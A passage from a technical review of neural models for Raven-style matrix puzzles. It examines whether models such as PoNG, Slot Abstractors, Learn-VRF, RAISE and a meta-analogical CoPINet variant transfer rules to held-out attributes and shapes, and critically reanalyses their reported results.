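Once the model has solved the familiar attributes, it has to choose between the correct shape and one wrong shape. Its score of 2.7% means it chose the wrong shape almost every time, which it could do only by distinguishing the two. A preference for repeated shapes, learned from the constant rule in training, is the likely cause. But it cannot fully explain the score, because a wrong shape picked at random would match another shape in the row only some of the time.

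WReN never learned the task, solving only 23.4% of the validation puzzles, so its test score of 15.1% on held-out type doesn't show whether it misapplied rules. CoPINet is an intermediate case, with 58.8% in validation and 19.8% in testing.

The stronger models, DRNet and RelBase, show a milder form of MRNet's problem. With type held out, they solved more than 93% of the validation puzzles but scored about 39% on single objects, about 11 points below what guessing on type would give. This suggests that the training rule still biases them toward wrong answers on some puzzles.

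### Learning a new component from examples

Małkiński and Mańdziuk also tested whether experience with one kind of puzzle speeds up learning on another. Their dataset I-RAVEN-Mesh lays a pattern of 1 to 12 lines over ordinary I-RAVEN puzzles. The number of lines or their position follows one of the four RAVEN rules. The attributes are new, but the model trains on puzzles that contain them, so the experiment measures how quickly it learns, not whether it can apply a rule without examples.

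One experiment compared models trained from scratch on I-RAVEN-Mesh with models first trained on all of I-RAVEN. With only 1/64 of the I-RAVEN-Mesh training set, about 650 puzzles, the earlier training raised accuracy by 50.6 points for DRNet and 34.8 points for SCL. RelBase gained less than 15 points, even though it was among the best models on held-out attributes. With the full training set, the gain shrank to 9.0 points for DRNet and 5.9 for SCL.

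Much of this gain could come without rules transferring to lines, because the shapes underneath follow the same rules as before and the model already knows how to handle them. That cannot explain all of DRNet's gain. At least one wrong candidate differs from the correct one only in its lines, so a model that ignored the lines could score at most 50%. If DRNet trained from scratch did no worse than chance, the pretrained version must have reached about 63%, so it must have learned from those 650 puzzles to use the lines. It is unclear whether its earlier knowledge of progression helped it do so.

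### Why rules stay tied to attributes

One proposed cause is that networks encode a rule and its attribute together. WReN's network g receives whole panel vectors in which size, colour and shape are mixed. It need not use the same weights for "larger than the panel before" and "darker than the panel before", so it can learn progression on size without learning anything about progression on colour. This interpretation fits the results on PGM, where WReN generalises fairly well to new combinations of familiar triples but not to new triples made from familiar parts.

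The rule labels in A-I-RAVEN may strengthen the tie between a rule and the attributes it was trained on. Earlier studies had found that PGM-style labels lowered accuracy on RAVEN, and Małkiński and Mańdziuk fixed this by giving each pairing of a rule with an attribute, such as "progression on colour" or "progression on size", its own digit. When colour is constant throughout training, the digit for progression on colour is always 0, so the loss trains the network to predict that this pairing never occurs. Training the same models without labels would show how much this matters.

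The other proposed cause is that training only rewards a model for treating the held-out attribute as constant. The regimes that replace the constant rule with another one partly test this. With colour held out, the best score was 70.0% when colour was constant in training, 75.6% when it always followed progression, 66.7% with arithmetic and 65.7% with distribute three. Letting colour change did not consistently help, which suggests that the problem is training on a single fixed rule for an attribute, whichever rule it is. The comparison is rough, because the test rules also differ between regimes and the 75.6% score varies by 10 points between seeds.

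In PGM's held-out regime, a model can ignore the colour of shapes. Its image network can then drop colour from the panel vectors, so later parts of the model have no colour information to apply a rule to. A-I-RAVEN models have to read colour. This difference could explain why colour shows some transfer in A-I-RAVEN and none in PGM, though the two datasets also differ in their rules, layouts and size.

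A darker grey or a larger circle is visibly further along a scale, but the order of shapes, such as triangle, square, pentagon, is a convention that a model cannot learn if shape type never changes in training. Even a model that had fully learned progression might therefore be unable to identify the next shape. Distribute three does not depend on order, however, and a model that transferred only this rule would score above 50% in the single-object layout. The best of the 13 models, STSN, scored 48.5%.

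## Models built to treat every attribute alike

If networks tie progression to size because nothing in their design separates the two, designers can make the same weights process every attribute. The model can then use whatever it learns about progression from size for colour too. This is the main alternative to meta-learning, and it needs only ordinary training.

A high score on a held-out attribute is harder to interpret for such a model, because its designers may have supplied part of the solution, such as objects already separated from the background, a list of the attributes, or the general form of the rules. A model that receives size and colour as two numbers has much less to transfer than one that receives pixels.

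### PoNG

In *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks*, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025) introduced PoNG (Pathways of Normalized Group Convolution). The model works from pixels and has 3.1 million weights, about an eighth as many as DRNet.

A panel encoder (a small image network) first turns each panel into a vector of 800 numbers and adds 25 learned numbers that mark the panel's place in the grid. The second part, the reasoner, stacks the vectors of the eight given panels and one candidate into a table with nine rows, one per panel, and 825 columns. The table passes through three blocks. Each block has four parallel pathways and adds up their outputs:

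- P1 combines the nine panels within each column, using the same weights for every column.
- P2 does the same with windows of seven neighbouring columns, in two layers.
- P3 splits the nine panels into the three rows of the puzzle, applies one shared set of weights to each row, and adds the results.
- P4 works like P3 but on pairs of puzzle rows.

Sharing weights across columns could make a rule independent of its attribute. Suppose one column encodes size and another encodes colour. If P1 multiplies the panels of the third row by 1, −2 and 1 and adds the products, the sum is zero whenever the values rise in equal steps, whichever column they are in. However, nothing forces the encoder to keep size and colour in separate columns, so the design encourages this solution but does not guarantee it.

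P3 and P4 also normalise their outputs within each group of panels. In its simplest form, normalisation within a puzzle replaces each value x in a group by

z = (x − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Normalisation turns both the sizes 1, 2, 3 and the grey levels 6, 7, 8 into −1.22, 0, 1.22. A network that receives only the normalised numbers gets the same input for both rows, so whatever it learned about progression on one applies to the other. But normalisation also removes information needed for the arithmetic rule, which 1, 2, 3 satisfies (1 + 2 = 3) and 6, 7, 8 does not. PoNG avoids this problem because P1 and P2 do not normalise in this way.

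After the last block, a small network scores each candidate. Two more networks predict the puzzle's rules, and their errors are part of the training loss. PoNG's designers therefore supplied a rule label for every training puzzle, as well as the division of the puzzle into rows.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent on I-RAVEN and the four main A-I-RAVEN regimes for the full model and for versions with one part removed. Each score is an average over three training runs.

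| Held out | Best of 13 earlier models | PoNG | Without normalisation | Without P3 and P4 | Without P1 and P2 | Without rule labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (I-RAVEN) | 90.9 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 95.6 | 92.8 | 79.7 |
| Colour | 70.0 | 80.3 | 75.4 | 78.9 | 73.3 | 72.1 |
| Position | 77.5 | 79.3 | 80.3 | 78.6 | 76.4 | 75.1 |
| Size | 65.6 | 73.5 | 66.6 | 73.9 | 58.4 | 64.9 |
| Type | 49.5 | 59.4 | 57.5 | 53.9 | 49.5 | 49.0 |

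PoNG beats every earlier model in all four regimes, but its scores are not equally good evidence of transfer. With one attribute held out, a model without transfer would score an estimated 50% on single objects and 62.5% on plain grids. PoNG's scores for colour and size are well above both estimates. Its 59.4% for shape type lies between them and varies by about seven points from run to run. Its 79.3% for position is no evidence of transfer, since a model can average about 79% by solving every puzzle in the four layouts where position never varies and half the puzzles in the other three.

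With two attributes held out, PoNG scored 44.7% on colour and size, 34.3% on colour and type, and 32.1% on size and type. The estimated scores without transfer are 25% for single objects and 37.5% for plain grids, so only the colour and size result shows clear transfer.

The best evidence comes from the regime in which colour always follows distribute three in training and one of the other rules in testing. PoNG scored 81.3% there, and the next best model scored 65.7%. A model that preferred colours already in the row would solve the constant puzzles. If it guessed under progression and arithmetic, it would score about 67% on single objects and 75% on plain grids, by this report's own estimate. PoNG's score suggests that it also transferred progression or arithmetic to colour in some puzzles.

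Tests that removed parts of the model only partly support the reasoning behind the design. Removing normalisation makes no difference on ordinary I-RAVEN but lowers accuracy by 4.9 points on held-out colour and 6.9 on held-out size, as one would expect if normalisation helps rules transfer. Małkiński and Mańdziuk also show puzzles in which the model without normalisation missed a colour progression and chose an answer that was wrong only in colour. Yet removing the row-sharing pathways, P3 and P4, along with their normalisation lowers accuracy by only 1.4 points on colour and not at all on size. Normalisation may therefore mainly correct a weakness that these pathways would otherwise introduce. P1 and P2, which share weights across columns but not across puzzle rows, matter more. Some of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

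The last column shows results without labels such as "progression on size", which are suspected of tying rules to attributes. PoNG did worse without them on every held-out attribute, so on balance the labels help. But they help more on familiar puzzles. The gap between I-RAVEN and held-out colour is about 16 points with labels and 8 without, so the labels may still tie rules more closely to attributes.

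### Attention that passes on relations

Another way to keep a rule from being tied to one attribute is to hide the attribute from the part of the model that reasons. *Slot Abstractors* (Mondal, Cohen and Webb, 2024) does this in two steps.

The model first separates each image into objects. It has a fixed number of vectors, called slots, which compete for the image's pixels. The model learns to reconstruct the image from its slots, and each slot usually comes to represent one object, even without object labels. For each slot, the model keeps one vector, z, for what the object looks like and another, m, for where it is.

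The second step uses attention, the operation by which each element of a transformer gathers information from the others, weighted by how well they match. Ordinary attention compares the elements' features and then passes those features on. Relational attention compares features but passes on positions. For object i, the first layer computes, in simplified form,

sᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ mⱼ, where Aᵢⱼ is large when the features zᵢ and zⱼ match

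If a black triangle matches the objects in two other panels, sᵢ is a blend of those two places. A white star that matches objects in the same places gives much the same result. Later layers receive the pattern of matches and no description of the objects, so a rule they learn from one set of objects can apply to another.

Models that treat every attribute alike work well on unseen values when the rule depends on sameness. Mondal and colleagues trained a model on small and medium rubber cubes in four colours and tested it on large metal spheres and cylinders in four other colours. It scored 96.3% on matching pairs that show the same relation and 91.6% on completing patterns such as ABA. In a two-dimensional version with 100 characters, only five of which appeared in training, it scored between 91.6% and 96.4% on four tasks. On one of these, identifying which of three characters is missing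 from a row, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 43.9% when the researchers replaced relational attention with ordinary attention.

Progression is harder for this design because it depends on order as well as sameness. PGM tests both. The table compares the Slot Abstractor's accuracy with the scores that Małkiński and Mańdziuk list for PoNG and DRNet.

| PGM regime | Slot Abstractor | PoNG | DRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
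| Neutral | 91.5 | 98.1 | 99.1 |
| Interpolation | 91.6 | 75.2 | 83.8 |
| Held-out pairs of attributes | 63.3 | 92.1 | 93.7 |
| Held-out pairs of triples | 78.3 | 97.7 | 78.1 |
| Held-out triples | 20.4 | 46.1 | 48.8 |
| Held-out line-type | 16.7 | 16.9 | 27.9 |
| Held-out shape-colour | 14.3 | 12.6 | 13.1 |
| Extrapolation | 39.3 | 19.9 | 22.2 |

The Slot Abstractor trained without rule labels, unlike PoNG, and its scores come from one trained model per regime. Its advantage is in interpolation and extrapolation, where only the values are new. Part of that advantage may arise because Mondal and colleagues first trained the slots on images from the neutral regime, which contain the full range of sizes and colours, and then froze them. The test values were therefore new to the reasoning part of the model but not to the part that perceives objects.

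On unseen rule–attribute pairs, PoNG and DRNet solve nearly half the puzzles, compared with 19.0% for WReN in 2018. All three models still score at or near chance on shape colour, the strictest test. Earlier models may have failed this test because their image networks discarded shape colour when it never helped to find an answer. That is unlikely to be the whole reason here, because the slots had to redraw coloured shapes and were then frozen. Colour information probably reached the relational layers, which could still have learned to ignore it.

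Models can transfer rules to shape colour in some kinds of puzzle. In the Visual Analogy Problems dataset, the top row shows a relation in one attribute, such as shape type, and the solver must choose which of four answers recreates it in another, such as line type. PoNG scored 81% when shape colour was the new target and 78% when line type was, against a chance level of 25%. Three older models scored between 76% and 82% on the same two tests, so PoNG's architecture explains little of this success. A more likely reason is the format, which requires the model to carry a relation from one attribute to another in both training and test puzzles.

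### Comparing objects bit by bit

The model in *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, from November 2026, takes the idea of hiding features further and replaces attention with logic. It also starts from slots, then converts each of a slot's 64 numbers into five bits. Each bit records whether the number exceeds one of five thresholds, so every object becomes a string of 320 bits.

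The next layer compares two objects at a time, bit by bit. For each position in the string, a small look-up table takes the bit from each object and returns 0 or 1. For instance, a table could learn to return 1 when the bits agree. All pairs of objects share the same tables. A star may produce a bit string that did not appear in training, but two stars still agree with each other in the way that two triangles do. Further layers of look-up tables process the results, and the candidate's score is the number of ones at the end.

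The researchers trained this network on 5,000 matrix puzzles made of simple shapes, then tested it without further training on puzzles made of card suits and stars. The slots had also been trained only on simple shapes, so this is a cleaner test of unseen values than the PGM experiment. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy on simple shapes, then on the new ones.

| Model | One rule | Two rules | Three rules |
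|---|---|---|---|
| Logic network | 94.4 → 83.8 | 84.7 → 75.9 | 80.3 → 70.4 |
| OCRA | 98.3 → 87.5 | 88.5 → 79.1 | 84.8 → 76.9 |
| Slot Abstractor | 99.5 → 92.3 | 92.1 → 80.0 | 88.3 → 78.3 |
| DeepIQ | 73.3 → 70.2 | 74.1 → 71.9 | 76.0 → 73.2 |

OCRA, a predecessor of the Slot Abstractor, passes every pair of objects to a transformer. OCRA and the Slot Abstractor both outscore the logic network on familiar and new shapes, although the logic network's reasoning stage needs about 400 times fewer arithmetic operations than the Slot Abstractor's. DeepIQ, a 2019 system with a separate subnetwork for each attribute, scores lowest on problems with one or two rules but loses only two to three points on the new shapes. All these results concern unseen values of shape, not transfer from one attribute to another.

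The logic network's designers gave it no list of attributes or rules, but they did fix which bits it compares. Much of its performance depends on that choice. When the network had to learn the connections itself, accuracy on a test of matching relations fell from 88.5% to 65.9%. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to read from the network's internal bits whether a rule ran along rows, columns or diagonals. On new shapes, the classifier's accuracy was 72.4% with the learned comparison tables and 70.4% with random ones, so the fixed connections alone made most of that information available.

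### One set of formulas

*Probabilistic Abduction for Visual Abstract Reasoning via Learning Rules in Vector-symbolic Architectures* (Hersche, di Stefano and colleagues, 2024) presents Learn-VRF, a model that takes each attribute's values directly from the data I-RAVEN stores about every puzzle instead of from images. It uses the same small set of formulas for all attributes.

The model represents each value as a vector of 1,024 numbers. The encoding is such that one operation on two vectors corresponds to adding the values and another corresponds to subtracting them. In terms of ordinary numbers, every formula has the form

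x₃₃ = (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) − (c₄ + c₅ + c₆)

where x₃₃ is the missing value in row 3, column 3, and each c is either the value in one of the other panels or zero. All four RAVEN rules fit this template:

- constant: x₃₃ = x₃₂
- arithmetic (addition): x₃₃ = x₃₁ + x₃₂
- progression: x₃₃ = x₃₂ + (x₃₂ − x₃₁)
- distribute three: x₃₃ = (x₁₁ + x₁₂ + x₁₃) − (x₃₁ + x₃₂)

Earlier systems of this kind used formulas written by hand, but Learn-VRF learns them through training. Each c begins as a weighted mixture of all the panels and zero, and training adjusts the weights, about 5,000 in total. To solve a puzzle, the model tries every formula on the first two rows, where the third value is known. It then predicts the missing value with the formula that fits best, or with an average weighted towards the formulas that fit well.

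The model does not always learn the formulas a person would write. For progression, it found x₃₃ = x₃₁ + (x₁₃ − x₁₁), which adds the total change along the first row to the first value of the third row. Suppose the grey levels are 2, 4, 6 in the first row and 3, 5 in the third. The formula gives 3 + (6 − 2) = 7, the correct answer. The same formula works if the numbers are sizes. Another learned formula, x₃₃ = x₃₁ + x₁₁ − x₁₂, covers both the constant rule and one version of distribute three.

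Hersche and colleagues tested Learn-VRF on unseen rule–attribute pairs, using single-object puzzles. In each of 11 experiments, they removed one pair, such as progression on colour, from the training set and tested only on that pair. Learn-VRF scored between 98.8% and 100%. A comparison model received the same attribute values but used a separate network for each attribute. It solved 97.6% of ordinary single-object puzzles but only 14.8% to 75.0% of those with unseen pairs.

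Both models received the attributes ready-made, so the difference shows the effect of sharing the formulas. But the result follows largely from the design. Because size and colour are numbers on similar scales and one formula serves both, a formula learned from size works for colour without further generalisation. Nothing in the formulas would prevent them from working on an attribute that no training rule had governed, but the experiments did not test this.

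The supplied data also number the shapes in order, which removes the difficulty that models working from pixels have with that order. Learn-VRF scored 100% on progression of shape type when that combination of rule and attribute was missing from training.

The designers also supplied the template and set the number of formulas to match I-RAVEN's rules. The template allows only sums and differences, so it cannot express the logical rules that govern the position of objects in a grid, such as "filled wherever either of the first two panels is filled". Even on familiar pairs, Learn-VRF scored 73.5% on two-by-two grids and 50.9% on three-by-three grids.

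### Rules selected or fitted for each puzzle

RAISE, introduced in *Towards Generative Abstract Reasoning* (Shi, Li and Xue, 2024), attempts the harder problem of sharing rules across attributes that the model has to find in pictures. An encoder turns each panel into eight short vectors, called latent concepts. Ideally, each concept represents one attribute, such as size, and any left over stay unused. RAISE also learns four "atomic rules", each a small network that fills in a concept's missing value from its values in the other panels.

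For each concept, RAISE summarises the changes along the rows and columns, selects one of the four rules, and applies it. A decoder draws the missing panel from the completed concepts, and the model chooses the candidate whose concepts are closest to its prediction. All eight concepts share the same four rules and selection network, so if RAISE has learned the constant rule from colour and shape type, it can also select that rule for size.

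Shi and colleagues tested RAISE on rule–attribute pairs that were missing from training. In one test, they kept every single-object puzzle with constant size out of training. In a second test, where the puzzles had one object inside another, they held out arithmetic and distribute three on the inner object's attributes. They report that RAISE remained more accurate than the other solvers in these tests. The attributes themselves were familiar in both tests, since size, for example, followed other rules in training.

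RAISE needed less supervision than Learn-VRF but still needed some. It took the number of rules from the dataset's labels and trained with rule labels for 5% of the puzzles in layouts without grids, 20% when a grid sits inside an object, and all puzzles in plain grids. The labels give the rule for each attribute but don't identify the attribute, so the training procedure works out which concept corresponds to which label. On ordinary I-RAVEN, RAISE averaged 92.1% with labels and 67.7% without any. On single-object puzzles, it scored 99.8% with labels and 56.6% without. Finding attributes in pictures therefore still depends heavily on having rule labels for at least some puzzles.

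ALANS, by Chi Zhang and colleagues, uses algebra to fit a rule to each puzzle's own panels, much as a meta-learner adapts to a support set, so it does not need rule labels. Because it fits a new rule to every puzzle, it should in principle not favour the attributes that its rules governed in training. According to *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, however, it still relies on a fixed way of breaking a scene into parts.

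Other researchers have had trouble reproducing good results with ALANS. In the comparison by Małkiński and Mańdziuk, it scored 27.0% on ordinary I-RAVEN and between 15.2% and 23.3% on the four main A-I-RAVEN regimes. Shi and colleagues found that it hardly converged when trained from scratch, but it reached 62.8% on I-RAVEN when they started from weights its designers had published. The low A-I-RAVEN scores are poor evidence about whether fitting a rule to each puzzle helps transfer, because the model had not learned to solve ordinary I-RAVEN puzzles either.

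## Meta-learning from pairs of analogous puzzles

The networks in the previous section are built to treat attributes alike. Kim and colleagues instead took an existing network and changed its training. They paired puzzles that look different but follow the same rules, and trained the network to represent the two puzzles in each pair similarly. In 2020 they reported that a model meta-trained this way "generalizes to the same visual reasoning problem with unseen attributes".

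However, only the shapes are new, and no experiment in the paper holds out a whole attribute or a rule–attribute pair. The paper has two versions, a preprint from July 2020 and a revision published later that year at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Their experiments differ, and comparing them shows how stable the results are.

### CoPINet, the base model

The existing network was CoPINet. In *Learning Perceptual Inference by Contrasting*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) designed it around the idea that people learn a concept more easily by comparing cases. CoPINet places each of the eight candidates in the empty panel and computes a set of features F for each completed matrix. A part called the contrast module then subtracts what the candidates have in common:

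contrast(Fₐ) = Fₐ − h(Σ Fₐ′), where a′ runs over all eight candidates

Here h is a small learned transformation. The information left for each candidate is mainly how it differs from the others. The module can occur several times in the network.

The loss function also compares candidates. The network gives each completed matrix a score f, and training maximises

log σ(f(correct) − b) + Σ log(1 − σ(f(wrong) − b))

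where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, b is a fixed baseline, and the sum runs over the seven wrong candidates. This pushes the correct candidate's score far above the baseline and every wrong one far below it. A separate branch guesses a rule for each attribute from the eight given panels and passes the guess to the contrast modules. It needs no rule labels.

CoPINet solved 91.4% of RAVEN's test puzzles, compared with 84.4% for human participants. Its accuracy fell to 90.0% when Zhang and colleagues removed the rule-guessing branch, to 86.2% when they also replaced the loss with a standard one, and to 20.8% when they also removed the contrast module. CoPINet needed many training puzzles, though, scoring 86.4% after training on 21,000 but only 44.5% after training on 658. Kim and colleagues tried to fix this weakness, and they also tested their method on transfer to new shapes.

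### Learning by comparing examples

They used contrastive learning, which Le-Khac, Healy and Smeaton (2020), in *Contrastive Representation Learning*, describe as learning by comparing. The network turns each example into a vector, and training pulls the vectors of similar examples together and pushes those of dissimilar examples apart. With photographs, a common method is to crop and recolour one photo in two ways and treat the results as similar, while treating different photos as dissimilar, so the network doesn't need labels that name the objects.

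The choice of pairs determines what the network learns to ignore. A network trained on pairs that differ only in cropping learns to ignore cropping. By the same logic, a network trained on pairs of matrix puzzles that share their rules but show different shapes should learn to ignore the shapes.

Kim and colleagues use a loss with one term for each kind of pair. With a minus sign added so that lower is better, it is

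loss = −log K(X, Xₐ) − log(1 − K(X, Xₙ)), where K(X, X′) = exp(−λ · D(X, X′))

X stands for the eight given panels of a puzzle, Xₐ for an analogous set of panels with the same rules, and Xₙ for a set without those rules. D is a distance between the network's representations of two sets, and λ sets its scale. The similarity K is 1 at distance 0 and falls towards 0 as the distance grows.

With λ = 1, the loss for an analogous pair equals the distance between its two puzzles. For a non-analogous pair, the loss is 2.35 at a distance of 0.1 but only 0.05 at a distance of 3. Training therefore keeps pulling analogous puzzles closer, but barely pushes the others once they are reasonably far apart. The loss does not use the candidate answers, so it can be computed without knowing the correct one.

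### Comparing a puzzle with damaged copies

The easiest way to obtain an analogous puzzle is to corrupt part of the original. Kim and colleagues make eight copies of each puzzle, each with a different one of the eight given panels replaced by an image of random noise. They call the original the support and the copies the queries, though these terms have different meanings in an episode.

In the preprint, the copies are the only pairs made from a single puzzle. The published version adds non-analogous pairs by shuffling a puzzle's panels, which keeps all eight pictures but breaks the rules. A network that represents a puzzle only by its pictures, without their order, cannot distinguish the original from the shuffled copy.

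Kim and colleagues measure the distance between a puzzle and its copies in three ways:

- The inference version compares the network's guesses about the rules. The guess for the damaged copy should match the guess for the original.
- The variational version (the published paper calls it "latent") turns each puzzle into a probability distribution over 256 hidden numbers and measures how far the two distributions differ.
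- The generative version adds a decoder that redraws the panels. It has to produce the original pictures from the damaged copy, including the missing one, so the network has to work out what the noise replaced.

All three rely on the assumption that a puzzle keeps its rules when one panel is missing. It usually does, but the remaining panels may not be enough to determine the answer. Suppose grey levels follow the arithmetic rule and the third row begins with 2 and 3, so the missing value is 5. If noise replaces the panel with the 3, the matrix no longer determines the answer. The published training procedure still includes the answer loss for every damaged copy, with the same candidates and the same correct answer, so for some copies the only information about which candidate is correct comes from the candidates themselves.

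### Comparing different puzzles

The meta-learning part of the method compares two different puzzles. Kim and colleagues draw them from different sets and estimate from the network's own guesses how similar their rules are. If D is the distance between the two normalised guesses, the preprint weights the pair by

d = clamp(p − D) − clamp(D − n)

where clamp limits a number to the range from 0 to 1, and p and n are thresholds between 0 and 0.5. With both thresholds at 0.3, a pair at distance 0.1 has a weight of 0.2, and training pulls the two puzzles together. A pair at distance 0.8 has a weight of −0.5, and training pushes them apart.

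Since the weights come from the network's own estimates, an early mistake can reinforce itself. If the network wrongly predicts similar rules for two puzzles, the loss makes their representations even more alike. The published version still uses estimated similarity, but it also describes deliberately generating pairs with the same rules and different shapes or colours, which requires knowing the rules. *Effective Abstract Reasoning with Dual-Contrast Network* (Zhuo and Kankanhalli, 2022) accordingly counts the method among those that need symbolic labels as well as the correct answers.

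The way the network combines its rule guesses could matter for transfer between attributes. It has ten slots for attributes and chooses among six possible rules for each. It converts every slot's guess into a vector with the same weights, then adds up the ten vectors. The total does not record which slot a rule came from, so a puzzle with progression on size and constant colour could receive the same total as one with constant size and progression on colour. The cross-puzzle loss would then pull these two puzzles together, which is the training pressure a network needs to separate a rule from its attribute. However, nothing forces a slot to correspond to a real attribute, and an experiment with only new shapes cannot be used to tell whether the effect occurs.

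The preprint's final loss is the sum of three parts:

L = L(analogy) + L(contrastive) + L(answer)

The analogy loss compares a puzzle with its damaged copies, the contrastive loss compares different puzzles, and the answer loss is the one used in CoPINet. In the published version, Kim and colleagues average over pairs of puzzle sets with different attribute values, which they treat as tasks.

The method is meta-learning only in a loose sense. The network trains on many related sets of puzzles, but it has no inner step that adapts it to a particular set, and at test it solves pentagon puzzles without seeing any solved examples. Most of the experiments therefore test the combination of varied training puzzles and an extra loss, and only one, which uses MAML, includes adaptation. A reviewer of the paper by Kim and colleagues asked why the method was called "meta-analogical" and what the meta-training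 set was.

### Training on a few hundred puzzles

The low-data experiments reduce only the size of the training set. The test puzzles are ordinary RAVEN puzzles, with no unseen rules or attributes. The table gives accuracy in per cent from the published version.

| Training puzzles | CoPINet | With damaged copies | Copies and generative loss | Copies and all three losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 24.3 | 28.1 | 30.4 | 30.4 |
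| 35 | 32.5 | 34.6 | 36.2 | 33.6 |
| 77 | 45.2 | 45.6 | 51.2 | 47.0 |
| 161 | 50.0 | 50.6 | 53.4 | 57.0 |
| 322 | 54.3 | 58.1 | 60.5 | 64.3 |
| 651 | 60.0 | 69.1 | 65.6 | 71.8 |

The second column of scores is a control in which the network trains on the damaged copies as additional puzzles, without any loss that compares them with the original. At 651 puzzles, this raises accuracy by 9.1 points, and the three losses together add only 2.7 more. Each loss on its own does worse than the copies alone. The losses help more at 161 and 322 puzzles, where together they add about six points to the accuracy from the copies alone. Another reviewer objected that a method that generates extra training material should not claim to use little data, only to use its data more efficiently.

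The gains looked much larger in the preprint, where the generative version scored 62.0% with 651 puzzles and CoPINet scored 40.3%, a difference of almost 22 points. But Kim and colleagues had trained the generative version with a batch size (the number of puzzles a network processes before each update of its weights) of 2 and CoPINet with 32. In the published version, both have a batch size of 2 and the difference is 5.6 points, so about three quarters of the original gain came from the batch size.

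Changes to the network can have a similar effect. DCNet, which Zhuo and Kankanhalli designed to compare the third row with the two complete ones, scored 60.1% after training on 658 puzzles with only the correct answers as labels. With the full training set of 42,000 puzzles, it scored 93.6%. CoPINet with damaged and shuffled copies scored 93.7%.

### Pentagons and circles

For the transfer test, Kim and colleagues trained on puzzles with triangles, squares and hexagons, then tested on puzzles with pentagons and circles. They used only the single-object layout, which they describe as the simplest. The new shapes mainly display rules about size and colour. Each table cell gives the test scores in per cent, first without and then with the cross-puzzle loss.

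| Version | Batch size 2 | Batch size 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CoPINet | 48.75 → 51.25 | 25.00 → 48.75 |
| Damaged copies only | 58.75 → 61.25 | 51.25 → 50.00 |
| Inference | 61.25 → 62.50 | 45.00 → 55.00 |
| Variational | 56.25 → 62.50 | 43.75 → 53.75 |
| Generative | 73.75 → 63.75 | 43.75 → 47.50 |

The main result is that the generative version scored 73.75%, 25 points higher than CoPINet's 48.75%. The cross-puzzle loss, which is the meta-learning part, did not contribute to this difference. That loss helped in eight of ten comparisons, but it lowered the best score to 63.75%. At a batch size of 2, the loss added only half a point on average. At a batch size of 32, the generative version no longer scored better than the variational one.

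Each test set probably contained 80 puzzles, though the paper does not give the number. Every score in this table and in the preprint's table on transfer to other layouts is a multiple of 1.25, and one puzzle out of 80 is worth exactly 1.25 points. RAVEN's regular test set, by contrast, has 2,000 puzzles per layout. If there were 80 puzzles, CoPINet solved 39 and the generative version 59. The standard error, which measures how much a score varies with the choice of test puzzles, would then be about 5.6 points for scores near 50%.

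Only the 25-point difference is too large to attribute to the choice of 80 puzzles. The drop from 73.75% to 63.75% is eight puzzles, less than 1.5 standard errors of the difference, and most of the improvements from the cross-puzzle loss at a batch size of 2 are one or two puzzles. This table therefore does not establish whether the meta-learning part helps or hurts.

The standard error also leaves out variation between training runs, which Kim and colleagues could not measure because they used one fixed random seed. The published version gives a hint of this variation by repeating the single-object test with unmodified CoPINet at the same batch size. The model scored 57.5% this time instead of 48.75%, a difference of seven puzzles.

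In both versions of the paper, the validation set also contained the same new shapes as the test set. The researchers trained for up to 400 passes through the data and reported the test score at the point where validation accuracy was highest. The network never trained on pentagons, but its accuracy on them helped determine which version of the network was reported. This can produce a higher score than a researcher would get without knowing the new shapes. PGM and A-I-RAVEN avoid this problem by drawing validation puzzles from the same distribution as the training puzzles.

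### All seven layouts

The published version extends the test to all seven RAVEN layouts. The middle column shows scores for CoPINet trained with damaged and shuffled copies, and the last column shows scores when the training also includes pairs of different puzzles.

| Layout | CoPINet | Copies of one puzzle | Copies and pairs of puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 57.50 | 76.25 | 77.50 |
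| Two-by-two grid | 21.25 | 32.50 | 46.25 |
| Three-by-three grid | 46.25 | 46.25 | 70.00 |
| Side by side | 82.50 | 86.25 | 88.75 |
| One above the other | 90.00 | 90.00 | 95.00 |
| One inside another | 55.00 | 66.25 | 67.50 |
| Grid inside an object | 43.75 | 53.75 | 63.75 |
| Average | 56.6 | 64.5 | 72.7 |

The cross-puzzle loss raised accuracy in every layout, by 8.2 points on average, which is better evidence for it than anything in the preprint. Of the 35 scores in the full table, which also covers versions without shuffled copies, 34 are multiples of 1.25, as they would be with 80 test puzzles per layout. The exception, 31.50, may be a misprint for 31.25. An average over seven layouts then covers 560 puzzles and has a standard error of about two points, so the choice of test puzzles alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

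Most of the improvement came in the three layouts with grids, where the pairs added between 10 and 24 points. On single objects, the network solved one more puzzle with the pairs. The reason is unclear, but a grid panel can contain several shapes, so new shapes may disturb the network's representation of the whole panel more, and training on varied puzzles may help to correct this. Separate scores for each rule are needed to tell whether the network also applies the rules better.

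### Adding MAML

In the appendix to the preprint, Kim and colleagues combine their method with MAML, which learns starting weights that adapt to a new task in a few gradient steps. They group puzzles into tasks by RAVEN's rule and attribute labels. Each episode has two to six tasks, with one solved puzzle from each for adaptation and one for testing. The meta-test puzzles again contain new shapes.

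| Tasks per episode | MAML | MAML with the analogy loss | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.1 | 59.2 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 64.6 | 82.6 | 18.0 |
| 4 | 62.9 | 90.4 | 27.5 |
| 5 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 34.8 |
| 6 | 59.1 | 95.7 | 36.6 |

These are the paper's highest scores for new shapes, and the analogy loss adds between 18 and 37 points. But they are not comparable with the 73.75% above because, as Kim and colleagues note, the test settings differ. If the model adapted to each test task in the usual way, it first trained on solved puzzles with pentagons and circles, so the shapes were no longer new when it answered the queries. This experiment tests fast learning, while the others test transfer without examples.

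The description is also somewhat unclear about what the model predicts. In MAML experiments, a model usually sorts pictures into N classes, and Kim and colleagues say they replaced "class" with "task". If the model had to sort puzzles into tasks, chance would be 50% with two tasks, and plain MAML would have done worse than guessing. The model more likely chose among eight candidates, with chance at 12.5%. In that case, an episode with six tasks also gives the model six solved puzzles to adapt to instead of two, which could explain some of the rise from 59% to 96%.

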